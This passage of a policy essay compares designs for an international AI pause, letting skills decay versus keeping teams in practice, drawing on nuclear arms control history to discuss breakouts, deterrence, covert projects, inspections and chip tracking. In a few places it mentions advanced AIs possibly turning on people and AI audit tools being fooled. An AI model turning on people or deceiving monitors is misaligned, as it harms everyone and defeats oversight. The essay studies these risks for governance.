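For AI, this suggests that the date of a pause matters more than how much effort then goes into eroding skills under the treaty. People learn something from each frontier run before the pause that no later agreement can remove, while a ban on the next run prevents anyone from learning its lessons. The comparison probably overstates how well engineered decay would work for AI, because Iran's engineers had no AI models that could preserve what they had learned.

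### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) as a precedent for monitoring the jobs of AI researchers and for offering them incentives as well as penalties. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists lost their income and status, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills. In response, the centre opened in Moscow in 1994 with American, European, Japanese and Russian backing, and paid former weapons scientists for civilian research. Over the next two decades it spent roughly $850 million on more than 2,500 projects. By its own count some 70,000 people took part, so it spent about $12,000 per participant.

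The results are hard to judge. Carrigan wrote in 2007 that official and academic reviews had found slow progress on re-employment, yet the feared exodus had never happened. Many scientists did emigrate, but to Western countries. Libya, North Korea and Pakistan did not recruit them in large numbers, though they were presumably short of nuclear expertise at the time. The grants may have prevented an exodus, or the danger may have been smaller than it looked.

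A survey of 602 Russian scientists by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber provides some evidence in favour of the grants. They reported in 2005 that about a fifth of the scientists would consider working for a year in a country such as Iran or North Korea, and that those who had received Western grants were less willing to go. Stated willingness is an imperfect guide to what the scientists would have done.

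In December 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined a related Department of Energy programme. More than half of the scientists on the projects it reviewed had never claimed any weapons experience, and officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. That kept the institutes running, which may have been reasonable if the aim was to stop people from leaving. As a way to let skills fade, the programme would have failed, because it brought in newcomers and kept the teams together.

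Carrigan adds that governments were wrong to focus on scientists who might emigrate rather than on students who train abroad and return home. Countries that succeed in building a bomb almost always rely on their own scientists, and many send their first generation abroad to train. Five South African laboratory heads had studied at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. As recently as 2003, Russia was training hundreds of Iranians at its nuclear reactor sites, while Western programmes concentrated on Russians who might leave. An AI treaty that covered only unemployed engineers would leave the same gap if universities in a non-member country kept teaching large-scale training.

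Governments could afford to redirect AI researchers and engineers into other work. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 a year to do something else would cost $2.5 billion, less than the United States spends each year on the research side of nuclear stewardship, though some of the best-paid researchers would want far more. Finding work that lets their skills fade would be harder. The MIRI draft encourages the obvious alternatives, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics, but an engineer who trains models for a pharmaceutical company is still doing fairly similar work. Governments would have to steer people into jobs that used less of their training, which would cost more and which they would be less willing to take.

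### When decay becomes hard to reverse

Ritchie's account of how to unmake a nuclear weapons complex offers treaty drafters a way to tell whether decay is deep enough to last. Materials, competencies, institutions and meanings hold a complex together, where meanings are the beliefs that make the work seem necessary and respectable. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, production stops but the other parts remain, perhaps dormant, and a government can reconnect them fairly easily. In strong decline, the parts themselves break up. The materials are gone, the skilled people have left, and what remains is hard to reassemble.

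The American nuclear weapons complex drifted toward decay in the 1990s without anyone ordering it. The end of the Cold War weakened the case for so many weapons, and senior officials lost interest. The armed services had no dedicated nuclear career track, and the laboratories struggled to attract and keep staff. Safety and environmental problems closed factories, including the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, and officials thought it would take at least 12 years to move the lost capabilities elsewhere. Critics called this structural disarmament, and the government spent heavily to reverse it. Ritchie concludes that such a complex survives only through constant effort and money, so a treaty could achieve some decay just by letting that support lapse.

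Ritchie uses nuclear testing as evidence that a capability fades even when a government tries to keep it. The test site once kept a roster of retired staff it could recall, but John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote in 2016 that testing would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". An air force analyst counted 15 specialties that a test needs, from drilling to nuclear chemistry, and argued that the United States no longer had the expertise to combine them. Both were much more pessimistic than the official timetable, which allows 24 to 36 months to prepare a test.

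The MIRI draft would produce weak decline in AI, judged by Ritchie's four parts. The chips would keep running, existing models would hold some of the competencies, and the companies would probably survive by selling access to those models. Strong decline would need something like Plan S's taboo and the dismantling of the chip industry, and even then someone might have copied the weights of the best models.

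The change in attitudes may last longest. Ritchie thinks the surest sign that a practice has ended for good is that people find it shameful, as they do slavery or chemical warfare. Plan S envisions this kind of stigma. But governments that want to build safe superintelligence one day would have to undo the stigma first, and the most conscientious people might be the last to return to the field.

Unmaking a complex also takes new institutions, which Ritchie calls governance of termination. The United States and the former Soviet states needed new laws, funds and agencies to dismantle weapons, guard nuclear material and employ scientists. For AI, the MIRI draft proposes a Research Controls division to set the boundaries of banned work, and a national agency in each country to stay in touch with researchers near those boundaries. The industry would probably fight these measures, since AI companies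 have far more money at stake than the weapons laboratories did. Ritchie lists organised interests, along with uneven costs and outside crises, among the factors that stall such efforts.

### What decay would cost

The effect on livelihoods depends on whom the treaty targets. A ban on frontier research would directly affect the 5,000 or so technical staff of the leading companies, and some of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. Dismantling chip making would affect many more people. Scher and colleagues count about a million employees at the most relevant hardware companies, though only a few thousand may be crucial. The forum proposal predicts a huge stock market crash and expensive compensation. Its author guessed Plan A would cause an initial crash 30–50% as large, because investors would fear the temporary halt might become permanent.

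The loss of academic freedom is harder to compensate. The closest American precedent for the MIRI draft's ban is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996. By then strong encryption software had spread around the world, which suggests that an idea that fits in a few pages of code may be hard to contain.

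The draft leaves penalties to each government but says they may need to be severe. A footnote suggests that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They think racing to superintelligence carries a larger risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the technology. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed not to carry out some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

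In the July discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project was open to stricter limits on what researchers may share, but warned that they would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety arguments. Another participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both knew of a very efficient method that nobody else did. Each could then run powerful systems in secret, so they would have less reason to trust each other than if both knew that neither had found such a method.

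Some useful research would also be lost. The MIRI draft exempts work on particular applications, but a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. Researchers unsure whether their work was exempt would wait for rulings, and some would change subject rather than risk prosecution. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI but admit that they may have to be broad within it. Safety work would suffer too if fewer people still knew how to retrain a model after somebody found a dangerous flaw in it.

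Most of these harms would begin on the first day of a pause, but skills take years to fade. A pause of two or three years would therefore disrupt careers, restrict publication and stop useful projects, yet nearly everyone who knew how to train a frontier model would still be young enough to do it again.

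## How each design deters a breakout

A pause lasts only while each government expects that cheating would fail. The other parties can defeat a breakout by stopping the cheater with sanctions, sabotage or force before it reaches the forbidden capability, or by matching it, which means restarting their own programmes before its lead becomes decisive. Stewardship relies mainly on matching the cheater, and engineered decay mainly on stopping it.

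Nuclear strategists have argued about this choice since 1946, and much of what they wrote carries over to AI.

### Deterrence without weapons

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, America's first serious plan for controlling atomic energy, proposed handing the dangerous nuclear plants to an international authority. The authority could not defend the plants against the army of the country where they stood, so the report proposed spreading them among the main powers. A government that seized the plants on its territory would gain little, because its rivals would seize theirs.

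*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces this idea through six decades. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, calls it countervailing reconstitution, which means deliberately keeping the ability to build nuclear weapons again in case someone else does. The strategist Herman Kahn defended a general version in 1960. Kahn reasoned that if a country could rearm fast, its rivals would expect cheating on an arms treaty to lead to an expensive race and no lasting advantage.

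The fullest version came from Jonathan Schell, a writer and disarmament campaigner, in *The Abolition* (1984). Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without a world government, which hardly anyone was willing to found. Nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make the weapons, so Schell proposed using it to enforce the ban. Governments would destroy their weapons but keep regulated preparations for making them, in an agreed state of readiness. If one country rearmed, the countries it threatened would do the same, and the world would return to something like the Cold War balance. Schell called this weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". The scheme required that no country be able to destroy another's ability to rearm, whether by a surprise attack or by secretly getting ahead.

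Schell's proposal is effectively stewardship, though it isn't called that. Michael O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings (2012), argues that any abolition treaty would also need clear rules for how the major powers might rearm if someone broke it. An AI treaty that relied on matching would need similar rules, covering who decides that a breakout has happened and how far the others may go in response. Without them, a government that restarted training to match a suspected violator could itself appear to be breaking the treaty.

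### The race to rebuild

The economist Thomas Schelling asked as early as 1962 what part deterrence would play in a disarmed world. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complained that supporters of abolition still had not worked through what would happen if a major war broke out. He thought of capability as a schedule of how many weapons a government could make and how soon. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two bombs. India, which already had weapons, might need a few weeks or less to rebuild after disarming.

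If war seemed close, every government would have to assume that the others were rebuilding, and would start rebuilding too. The first to finish a few weapons could use them on its rivals' laboratories and factories, or threaten to unless its rivals gave up, and would regard this as self-defence. Schelling therefore expected a dozen or so countries to keep hair-trigger plans for rearmament, run regular drills and pick out targets. "It would be a nervous world", he wrote, and he preferred the existing one, in which the nuclear powers had learned to live with each other's arsenals.

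Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, rejected Schell's idea more directly. He thought factories could not deter the way weapons can, and that countries would worry constantly that a rival could produce faster. He also feared that an aggressor could quickly seize territory while its opponents were still rebuilding their weapons, then count on them not to fight a nuclear war to get it back.

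Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on "virtual arsenals", replied that no government was likely to plan to fire each weapon as soon as it was ready. Ford finds little basis for this confidence. The faster side would have a strong reason to strike unless the slower side's factories could survive an attack. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, suggested that the first weapons each side rebuilt would stabilize the rest of the crisis. Ford answers that if a few ready weapons make a crisis safer, governments should never have given them up. This is a good argument against abolition, but it is less relevant to how ready a government should be to rebuild its weapons once it has disarmed.

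Much therefore depends on whether the capacity to rebuild would survive an attack. Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, both physicists, think governments could protect it in deep tunnels. Ford points out that a country would need working assembly plants, nuclear material, missiles and communications, so an enemy could stop it by destroying any one of these.

An AI stewardship programme would have similar weak points. Large data centres are hard to hide, and rivals would also learn where to aim from treaty inspections of the practice runs. Code and weights are easy to copy and store elsewhere, so the know-how would probably survive a strike that destroyed the chips. A country that got ahead might not need missiles, because it could use its stronger models to hack its rivals' systems while they were trying to restart.

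Engineered decay would slow a race to rebuild, leaving more time for talks, but it would not remove Schelling's problem, since the race would follow in any world where people could still rebuild. Schelling suggested, without much confidence, that governments might use a crisis to negotiate a quick "rearmament agreement", under which all sides would build small forces subject to existing inspections.

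### Forgetting at different rates

Ford also doubts that governments could keep the readiness that Schell's scheme requires. People would not forget the basic principles of a bomb, but the skills for building a modern one are easier to lose. Ford's examples come from the American weapons laboratories in the 1990s and 2000s, when they still had thousands of warheads and billions of dollars a year.

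When Rocky Flats closed in 1989, the United States lost the ability to make plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads. Los Alamos made its first replacement in 2003, but the pit did not pass its official quality review until 2007. Staff had switched from shaping the metal mechanically to casting it, which slightly changed how the pit behaved. That mattered because the warhead was designed with little margin for error. One expert asked Ford whether the country could make pits again after a gap of 20 or 50 years.

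The other example is a classified material code-named Fogbank. The United States made it in the 1980s for the W76 warhead, kept few records, and lost nearly all the staff who understood the process. When the warhead needed refurbishing, engineers built a new process and could not make it work. They produced acceptable Fogbank in 2008, at first without knowing what had fixed the problem. They later found that an accidental impurity in the old process, missing from the cleaner new one, had improved the material. The original makers could not have recorded this because they did not know it.

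A writer at Foreign Policy In Focus read Ford's cases as good news for disarmament, because it matters less that nobody can unlearn nuclear knowledge if that knowledge becomes too rusty to use. Ford objects that countries would not forget at the same rate. A country that kept its skills, by chance or on purpose, might for a time be the only one able to build a bomb. Mazarr thought this an easy problem, because a difference of a few hundred weapons would not let either side destroy the other's forces. Ford replies that a few hundred weapons could matter a great deal, and that a problem like Fogbank could delay one country for months or years at the start of a race.

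Ford's argument is stronger, at least for AI. Mazarr compared the sizes of rebuilt arsenals, but an AI pause is more likely to fail because of timing, since the first country to automate its research would speed up while the others were still hiring.

### Whether latent capability has deterred anyone

Some countries have long had the means to build nuclear weapons but have not built them, a condition researchers call nuclear latency. A few of Ford's cases suggest latency brings benefits. Soon after North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, flew to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese government. Japan's foreign minister then said that his country did not need nuclear weapons because the alliance would hold. Japan's ability to build a bomb had probably made the United States keener to reassure it. But latency can also provoke other countries.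 Ford notes that the mere prospect of an Iraqi or Iranian bomb shaped American policy for years, mostly to those countries' detriment.

Statistical studies disagree about how much latency protects a country. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) counted 31 countries that had gained the ability to enrich uranium or extract plutonium by 2012, ten of which went on to build weapons. They found that latent countries were less often the targets of military disputes. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark (2017) found little sign of this benefit. Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), concludes that latency can deter attacks and bring influence but can also set off conflicts and arms races.

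Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) argues that a country gains the most in bargaining from its latency when it has enough capability to make a threat to build the bomb believable, but not so much that nobody believes its promise to stop. For a stewardship treaty, this would mean that a team able to restart within days might frighten the other side more than deter it.

None of this work tests Schell's idea directly. It is about whether latency protects a country or helps it bargain, whereas a pause depends on whether latency in one country discourages another from breaking an agreement. No group of countries has ever disarmed while staying ready to rearm, so there is no record to study. Countries also don't acquire nuclear technology at random. Many latent states are rich, and several have American protection, which could explain why others leave them alone.

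### An example in months

An example with made-up numbers helps show when each way of defeating a breakout works. Suppose the other parties take four months to detect a breakout and another eight to stop it. Enforcement then succeeds if the cheater needs more than 12 months to reach the forbidden capability. Suppose also that a six-month lead is decisive. The rival starts its own programme when it detects the breakout, so the cheater's lead is four months plus the rival's restart time, minus the cheater's breakout time.

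| Skills during the pause | Cheater's breakout time | Rival's restart time | Enforcement | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides stay in practice | 9 months | 9 months | Fails, 3 months too late | Works, the cheater leads by 4 months |
| Both sides lose their skills | 30 months | 30 months | Works, with 18 months to spare | Works, the cheater leads by 4 months |
| The cheater keeps a secret team and the rival's skills lapse | 9 months | 30 months | Fails, 3 months too late | Fails, the cheater leads by 25 months |

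When both sides need the same time to break out, the cheater's lead is the four months it spent undetected, whether breakout takes nine months or thirty. Longer breakout times therefore help enforcement but not matching, so a stewardship treaty would gain more from faster detection. If the other parties took seven months to notice the cheating, matching would fail in the first row, but enforcement would still work in the second, at month 15.

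The third row shows the main danger of engineered decay, but it can happen only if the cheater keeps much of its skill. If its secret team needed 20 months to succeed, enforcement would still stop it at month 12. The treaty fails on both counts only if the cheater needs less than 12 months and the rival needs at least two months longer than the cheater. The outcome therefore depends on how well inspectors can find secret teams.

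Governments also hesitate to respond to violations. David Kay, a former weapons inspector whom Ford quotes, recalled that Allied inspectors ignored evidence of German violations of the Versailles treaty because admitting a violation would have forced their governments into unpleasant choices. Peter Wilson, a defence analyst, similarly doubted that an American president would resume making nuclear weapons if doing so would set off a worldwide arms race, unless the threat were extraordinary.

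In the example, three months of hesitation would extend the cheater's lead to seven months in the first two rows, and matching would fail. Enforcement would still work in the second row, with 15 months to spare, so skill decay on both sides leaves politicians more room to delay.

The example holds all its numbers fixed, but in practice the response window would change during the pause, as it does in Gan's model when compute grows.

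### A hidden project with 100,000 chips

Plan A avoids the restart because legal companies keep training models in the open. A hidden project would have to overtake rivals that never stopped. The AI Futures Project member who worried about covert projects under a shutdown gave the example of one with 100,000 chips, which would gain little geopolitical advantage under Plan A.

At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations in less than 12 days. In the Plan A scenario, the United States alone may have up to 5 billion H100-equivalents by 2032, 50,000 times as many. Under Plan S there would be no legal frontier projects to compare the covert project with. The project member imagined a shutdown still in place in 2040, with talks on how to restart AI safely dragging on. By then the covert project might have made its methods 10 to 100 times more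 efficient and be a few years from fully automating AI research.

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to need more than a decade for work that an open race would finish in about a year. The difference in chips probably explains most of this gap. If each tenfold increase in compute makes takeoff five times faster, as the project estimates, a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips would move about 19 times more slowly than one with all of them. That comparison overstates the gap because no single company has all the world's chips, and because Plan A would publish the methods that legal laboratories discovered, which a covert project could use.

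The estimate could be badly wrong if someone found a much more efficient way to train AI. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a commenter replied that such advances rarely work with far less compute than the frontier uses, and saw no reason to expect that to change under Plan A. Other participants thought researchers would probably find a much more efficient method eventually, and that publishing everything would then give it to covert projects too.

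This comparison leaves out one of Plan S's defences. A shutdown would leave more of the world's engineers out of practice, so the hidden project might struggle to hire. The project member was also uncertain, and thought the results of the group's own model might favour either plan.

### Threatening each other's data centres

Under Plan A, the legal companies' compute protects against small hidden projects but creates a larger danger if a government withdraws from the agreement. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes letting each side destroy the other's chips.

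Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI before it succeeded. They argued that such sabotage would be relatively easy. Plan A builds a similar threat into the treaty and calls it Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from China. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that the aim is to make progress reversible. If the deal broke down, the new data centres would be lost too, and the world would be roughly where it was before the deal.

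This threat matters because compute keeps growing under Plan A. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique, compares the accumulating chips to dry tinder piled up inside a city with a fire outside the gates. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster, so one that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 it would run about 600 times faster and take a day or less. Banned methods would accumulate too, because companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and treaty members would ban the ones they thought too dangerous. A government that broke out could use all the banned methods at once.

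In the worked example, a six-month lead at the old speed would shrink to about a week at 25 times that speed. A rival that took four months to notice a breakout could not match it, however well practiced its teams were. Plan A would therefore depend increasingly on stopping a cheater within days, even though it preserves more skill than the other plans.

Davidson doubts that governments could do this. Detection might take several days, and by then the cheater could have finished, or copied its weights and methods to a safe place. It could also disable the shut-off on its chips and send troops to defend its data centres. The arrangement would be harder to run with more countries. If Europe caught up with the leaders, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so the United States would have to trust China to help stop a European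 breakout.

Davidson worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's compute. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. By the same logic, China would have reason not to destroy American compute, because it would then lose its own. The strike would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040. Chips that both countries had put in storage, beyond the reach of the threat, would keep their old proportions, leaving China with about a tenth of America's compute. China would therefore suffer heavy losses to stop an American breakout and end up weaker relative to the United States.

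Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a violation, which would remove the hesitation. But a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy, and governments would have to hand AI systems the kind of decision that the pause is meant to postpone.

A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) adds that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but judging whether a training method is dangerous would fall to experts, who often disagree. Governments might also use the threat for other purposes. For example, China could trigger the destruction to gain an advantage if it decided that its economy depended less on chips than America's did. The scenario also has no rules for settling disputes short of destruction. When a Chinese company discovers a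 risky new way for AI models to keep learning after release, the two presidents settle the matter by arguing over the phone. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome something better, but that openness and mutual threats would still improve on the present situation.

Davidson may put too much weight on speed. A reviewer of the scenario argued that the danger of an intelligence explosion depends more on how much people know about alignment when it starts, and that they would know more after a longer pause. The reviewer also noted that neither people nor AIs would have to go as fast as their chips allowed. That seems right for a restart the parties have agreed on, but it is less reassuring if the pause collapses, because each side would then have a reason to use every chip it had.

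A treaty could keep teams in practice without letting compute grow this much, so Davidson's objection counts against Plan A's version of stewardship more than against stewardship itself. Davidson also objects that Plan A publishes all algorithms and lets China nearly catch up in compute, so if the threats failed, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. This objection applies beyond Plan A, because any treaty that keeps both sides equally skilled gives the weaker side some of that advantage. Washington would have to accept that to get a deal.

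### When matching the cheater is the disaster

All these versions of matching assume that a cheater mainly wants an advantage over its rivals. Ford points out that a country might want nuclear weapons for other reasons, such as fear of a neighbour's stronger army. Such a country might prefer a world in which everyone had rearmed to one in which it stayed weak, so its rivals' readiness to rearm would do little to deter it. Similarly, a government that thought the risks of AI were exaggerated, or expected to fall behind during the pause, might welcome an open race.

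A more basic difficulty is that AI could harm the country that built it. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that a country's own nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to explode by accident, but that under current conditions advanced AIs would more likely than not turn on people. If so, a rival that raced to match the cheater would add to the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each project had an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster that affected everyone. The total risk would rise from 20% with one project to 36% with two. Racing would probably raise both figures, since each side would have less time for safety work.

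In the first row of the worked example, matching only keeps one country from dominating the other, since both have the forbidden systems by month 13. In the second row, enforcement could stop the cheater at month 12, long before anyone had built such a system.

Plan A accepts some of this risk on the view that governments can keep AIs at the level of top human experts under control and use them to solve alignment. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reproduces remarks by Nate Soares of MIRI, who is more pessimistic and expects that people using AIs for alignment work will settle on wrong answers and press on. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but has seen no better concrete vision of a good future and thinks that trying it might produce evidence that would persuade governments to switch to Plan S.

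A threat to match a breakout is also less convincing from a government that shares Soares's fears. If its leaders believed that a race would probably kill everyone, they would not want to join one, and a cheater that knew this could ignore their ready teams. They would instead need a way to stop the breakout, and longer breakout times would help. A government that mainly feared losing to a rival would join a race much more readily, and the rival would know it. The two governments negotiating a pause may not share the same fear. If one relied on its trained teams and the other only on the power to shut projects down, each might see the other's preferred safeguard as preparation for cheating.

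## How each design affects trust and can be verified

A government that doubts a rival's motives might still accept a pause if it could check what the rival was doing. Under engineered decay, inspectors search for teams and projects that should no longer exist. Under stewardship, they visit known teams and try to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

### Checking that the work has stopped

In Article IX of their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose three ways to check a ban on AI research. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the restricted work or now work in related fields. The interviewee's home government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The treaty's technical body would track where these people work. Auditors from the two countries would work inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

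Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, but admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be much harder to spot.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible checks, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project. Scher expects the law to stop most of the work and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level. The leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so that is equivalent to 50 to 500 people. They would achieve little if they were scattered around the world without chips, but a government that gathered 150 of the best in one building could achieve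 much more.

Early experiments are very hard to detect because they need so few chips. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, and the MIRI draft allows 16 H100s outside monitored sites. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need a bigger cluster to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

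Engineered decay depends on people forgetting their skills, and inspectors also could not check whether they had. They could confirm that a laboratory had closed and that its staff had taken other jobs. Iraq is a discouraging precedent. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate cited Iraq's efforts to rebuild its group of weapons staff as a sign that its nuclear programme was restarting. International inspectors reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revival, but the United States invaded anyway. It learned that the skills had faded only after occupying the country, when the Iraq Survey Group searched it, questioned its scientists and concluded that Iraq's ability to restart the programme had decayed steadily since 1991.

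The survey also showed that know-how can outlast a programme. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge work, kept documents and parts buried in his Baghdad garden for about 12 years.

Destroying records can make verification harder too. South Africa took apart its six nuclear bombs around 1990 and destroyed most of the technical documents before it admitted to the programme in 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to reconstruct what had happened from surviving records and conversations with the people who had done the work. They were satisfied in the end, partly because those people were still there and willing to talk. An AI treaty that required deleting code and logs and dispersing staff at the start would leave its inspectors with less evidence.

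### How long a secret team could last

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, put its peak staff at about 30,000. Western governments suspected a violation, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. But they had no senior witness from inside the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989.

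*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes among the checks that need no new technology, with the caution that results depend on how many accomplices a cheater has and how loyal they are. The table gives the chance that at least one member of a secret team reports the team within five years, if each member acts independently. The first two reporting rates are invented. The third is based on Biopreparat, assuming that it averaged 10,000 staff over 15 years and that one senior scientist defected in that time.

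| Chance that a given member reports in a given year | Team of 20 | Team of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 53% |
| 1 in 150,000 | Under 0.1% | 0.5% |

The Soviet rate is probably too low an estimate for AI, because few Soviet citizens could travel and many of Biopreparat's employees did not know what their work was for. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher suggests cash rewards like those of America's financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Even so, a closed state could pick loyal staff, keep the team small and stop their families from leaving.

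An open state would find it harder to hide a team than a closed one, because staff can change jobs, talk to journalists or go to court. It could still do so. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed out of the newspapers, although Soviet spies infiltrated it. If both sides agreed to let skills fade, the United States would probably still worry more about a hidden Chinese team than China would about a hidden American one. As the deterrence example showed, one hidden team can be enough to make both ways of responding to a breakout fail.

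The MIRI draft would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so as written, each could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these visits, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Scher notes that no member has ever requested such an inspection.

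Interviews would be weak evidence by themselves. Suppose officials questioned 5,000 researchers, 20 of whom worked on a covert project, using a lie detector that caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people. It would flag 16 of the covert researchers and 498 of the honest ones. Real polygraphs may do worse, since Scher points out that scientists have not established their reliability for screening. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because lie detectors have become much better.

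### Inspecting teams that keep working

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a system in which states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material. Inspectors check these declarations by measuring material, comparing buildings with their plans and installing surveillance. Under some agreements, they also visit neighbouring sites that hold no nuclear material.

A stewardship treaty could work similarly. Each party would declare its teams, the clusters they use and their permitted training methods, and share the resulting research. Inspectors would then check how the computing was used. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 20,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a month. A practice run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations would use about 4% of that, so most of the inspectors' job would be to confirm that the other 96% served customers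 or sat idle.

The list of approved methods may be the most useful part for verification. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only methods on the list, and treat anything new as evidence of secret research. Scher considers this check especially valuable because a covert team with a promising idea would want to try it on a large cluster, and large clusters would be monitored. Companies would first have to disclose the methods they kept secret before the pause, so that inspectors could tell new methods from old ones.

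Auditors could also be on site every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher would add AI tools that read a laboratory's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, so companies would not have to show their secrets to foreign officials. Someone would still have to check that the tools were given all the code and that nobody had fooled them.

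Permitted work gives a cheater cover, though. Any training run by a former frontier team violates a total ban, but under stewardship the same run may be legal, so inspectors have to judge its size, method and perhaps purpose. When British and American experts visited Biopreparat's sites in 1991, its vaccine work let their hosts describe suspicious equipment as defensive or medical.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is harder when inspectors cannot easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is deeply embedded in the economy. AI has both problems. A complete ban would make military and civilian uses somewhat easier to distinguish, but the medical and industrial models that the MIRI draft permits would make this harder again.

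Stewardship also trains people who could later work on a covert project. A government could rotate engineers through a legal programme to give them regular practice on large clusters, then move them to a secret project.

But a list of known teams makes it easier to notice when people disappear. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. Inspectors could likewise suspect secret work if a stewardship team's best engineers left in the same month or the team stopped publishing. If the treaty banned publication and sent everyone into other jobs, inspectors could learn nothing from a lack of papers, and the people worth watching would be spread across thousands of ordinary employers.

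### Finding the chips and publishing the research

Plan A relies more on hardware and openness than on watching individuals. Astral Codex Ten explains that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the American and Chinese governments could order them to supply only licensed customers, and post auditors to check that they comply. Most existing chips are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

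Devices to monitor what happens inside the jointly audited data centres would take another one to two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The AI Futures Project's figure of 98.5% of chips located is a forecast, and current knowledge of where chips go is much poorer. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) summarises a study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who estimated that smugglers may have brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A joint US-Chinese search would have better access than researchers working from public evidence, but it would depend on each government reporting chips that it might prefer to keep.

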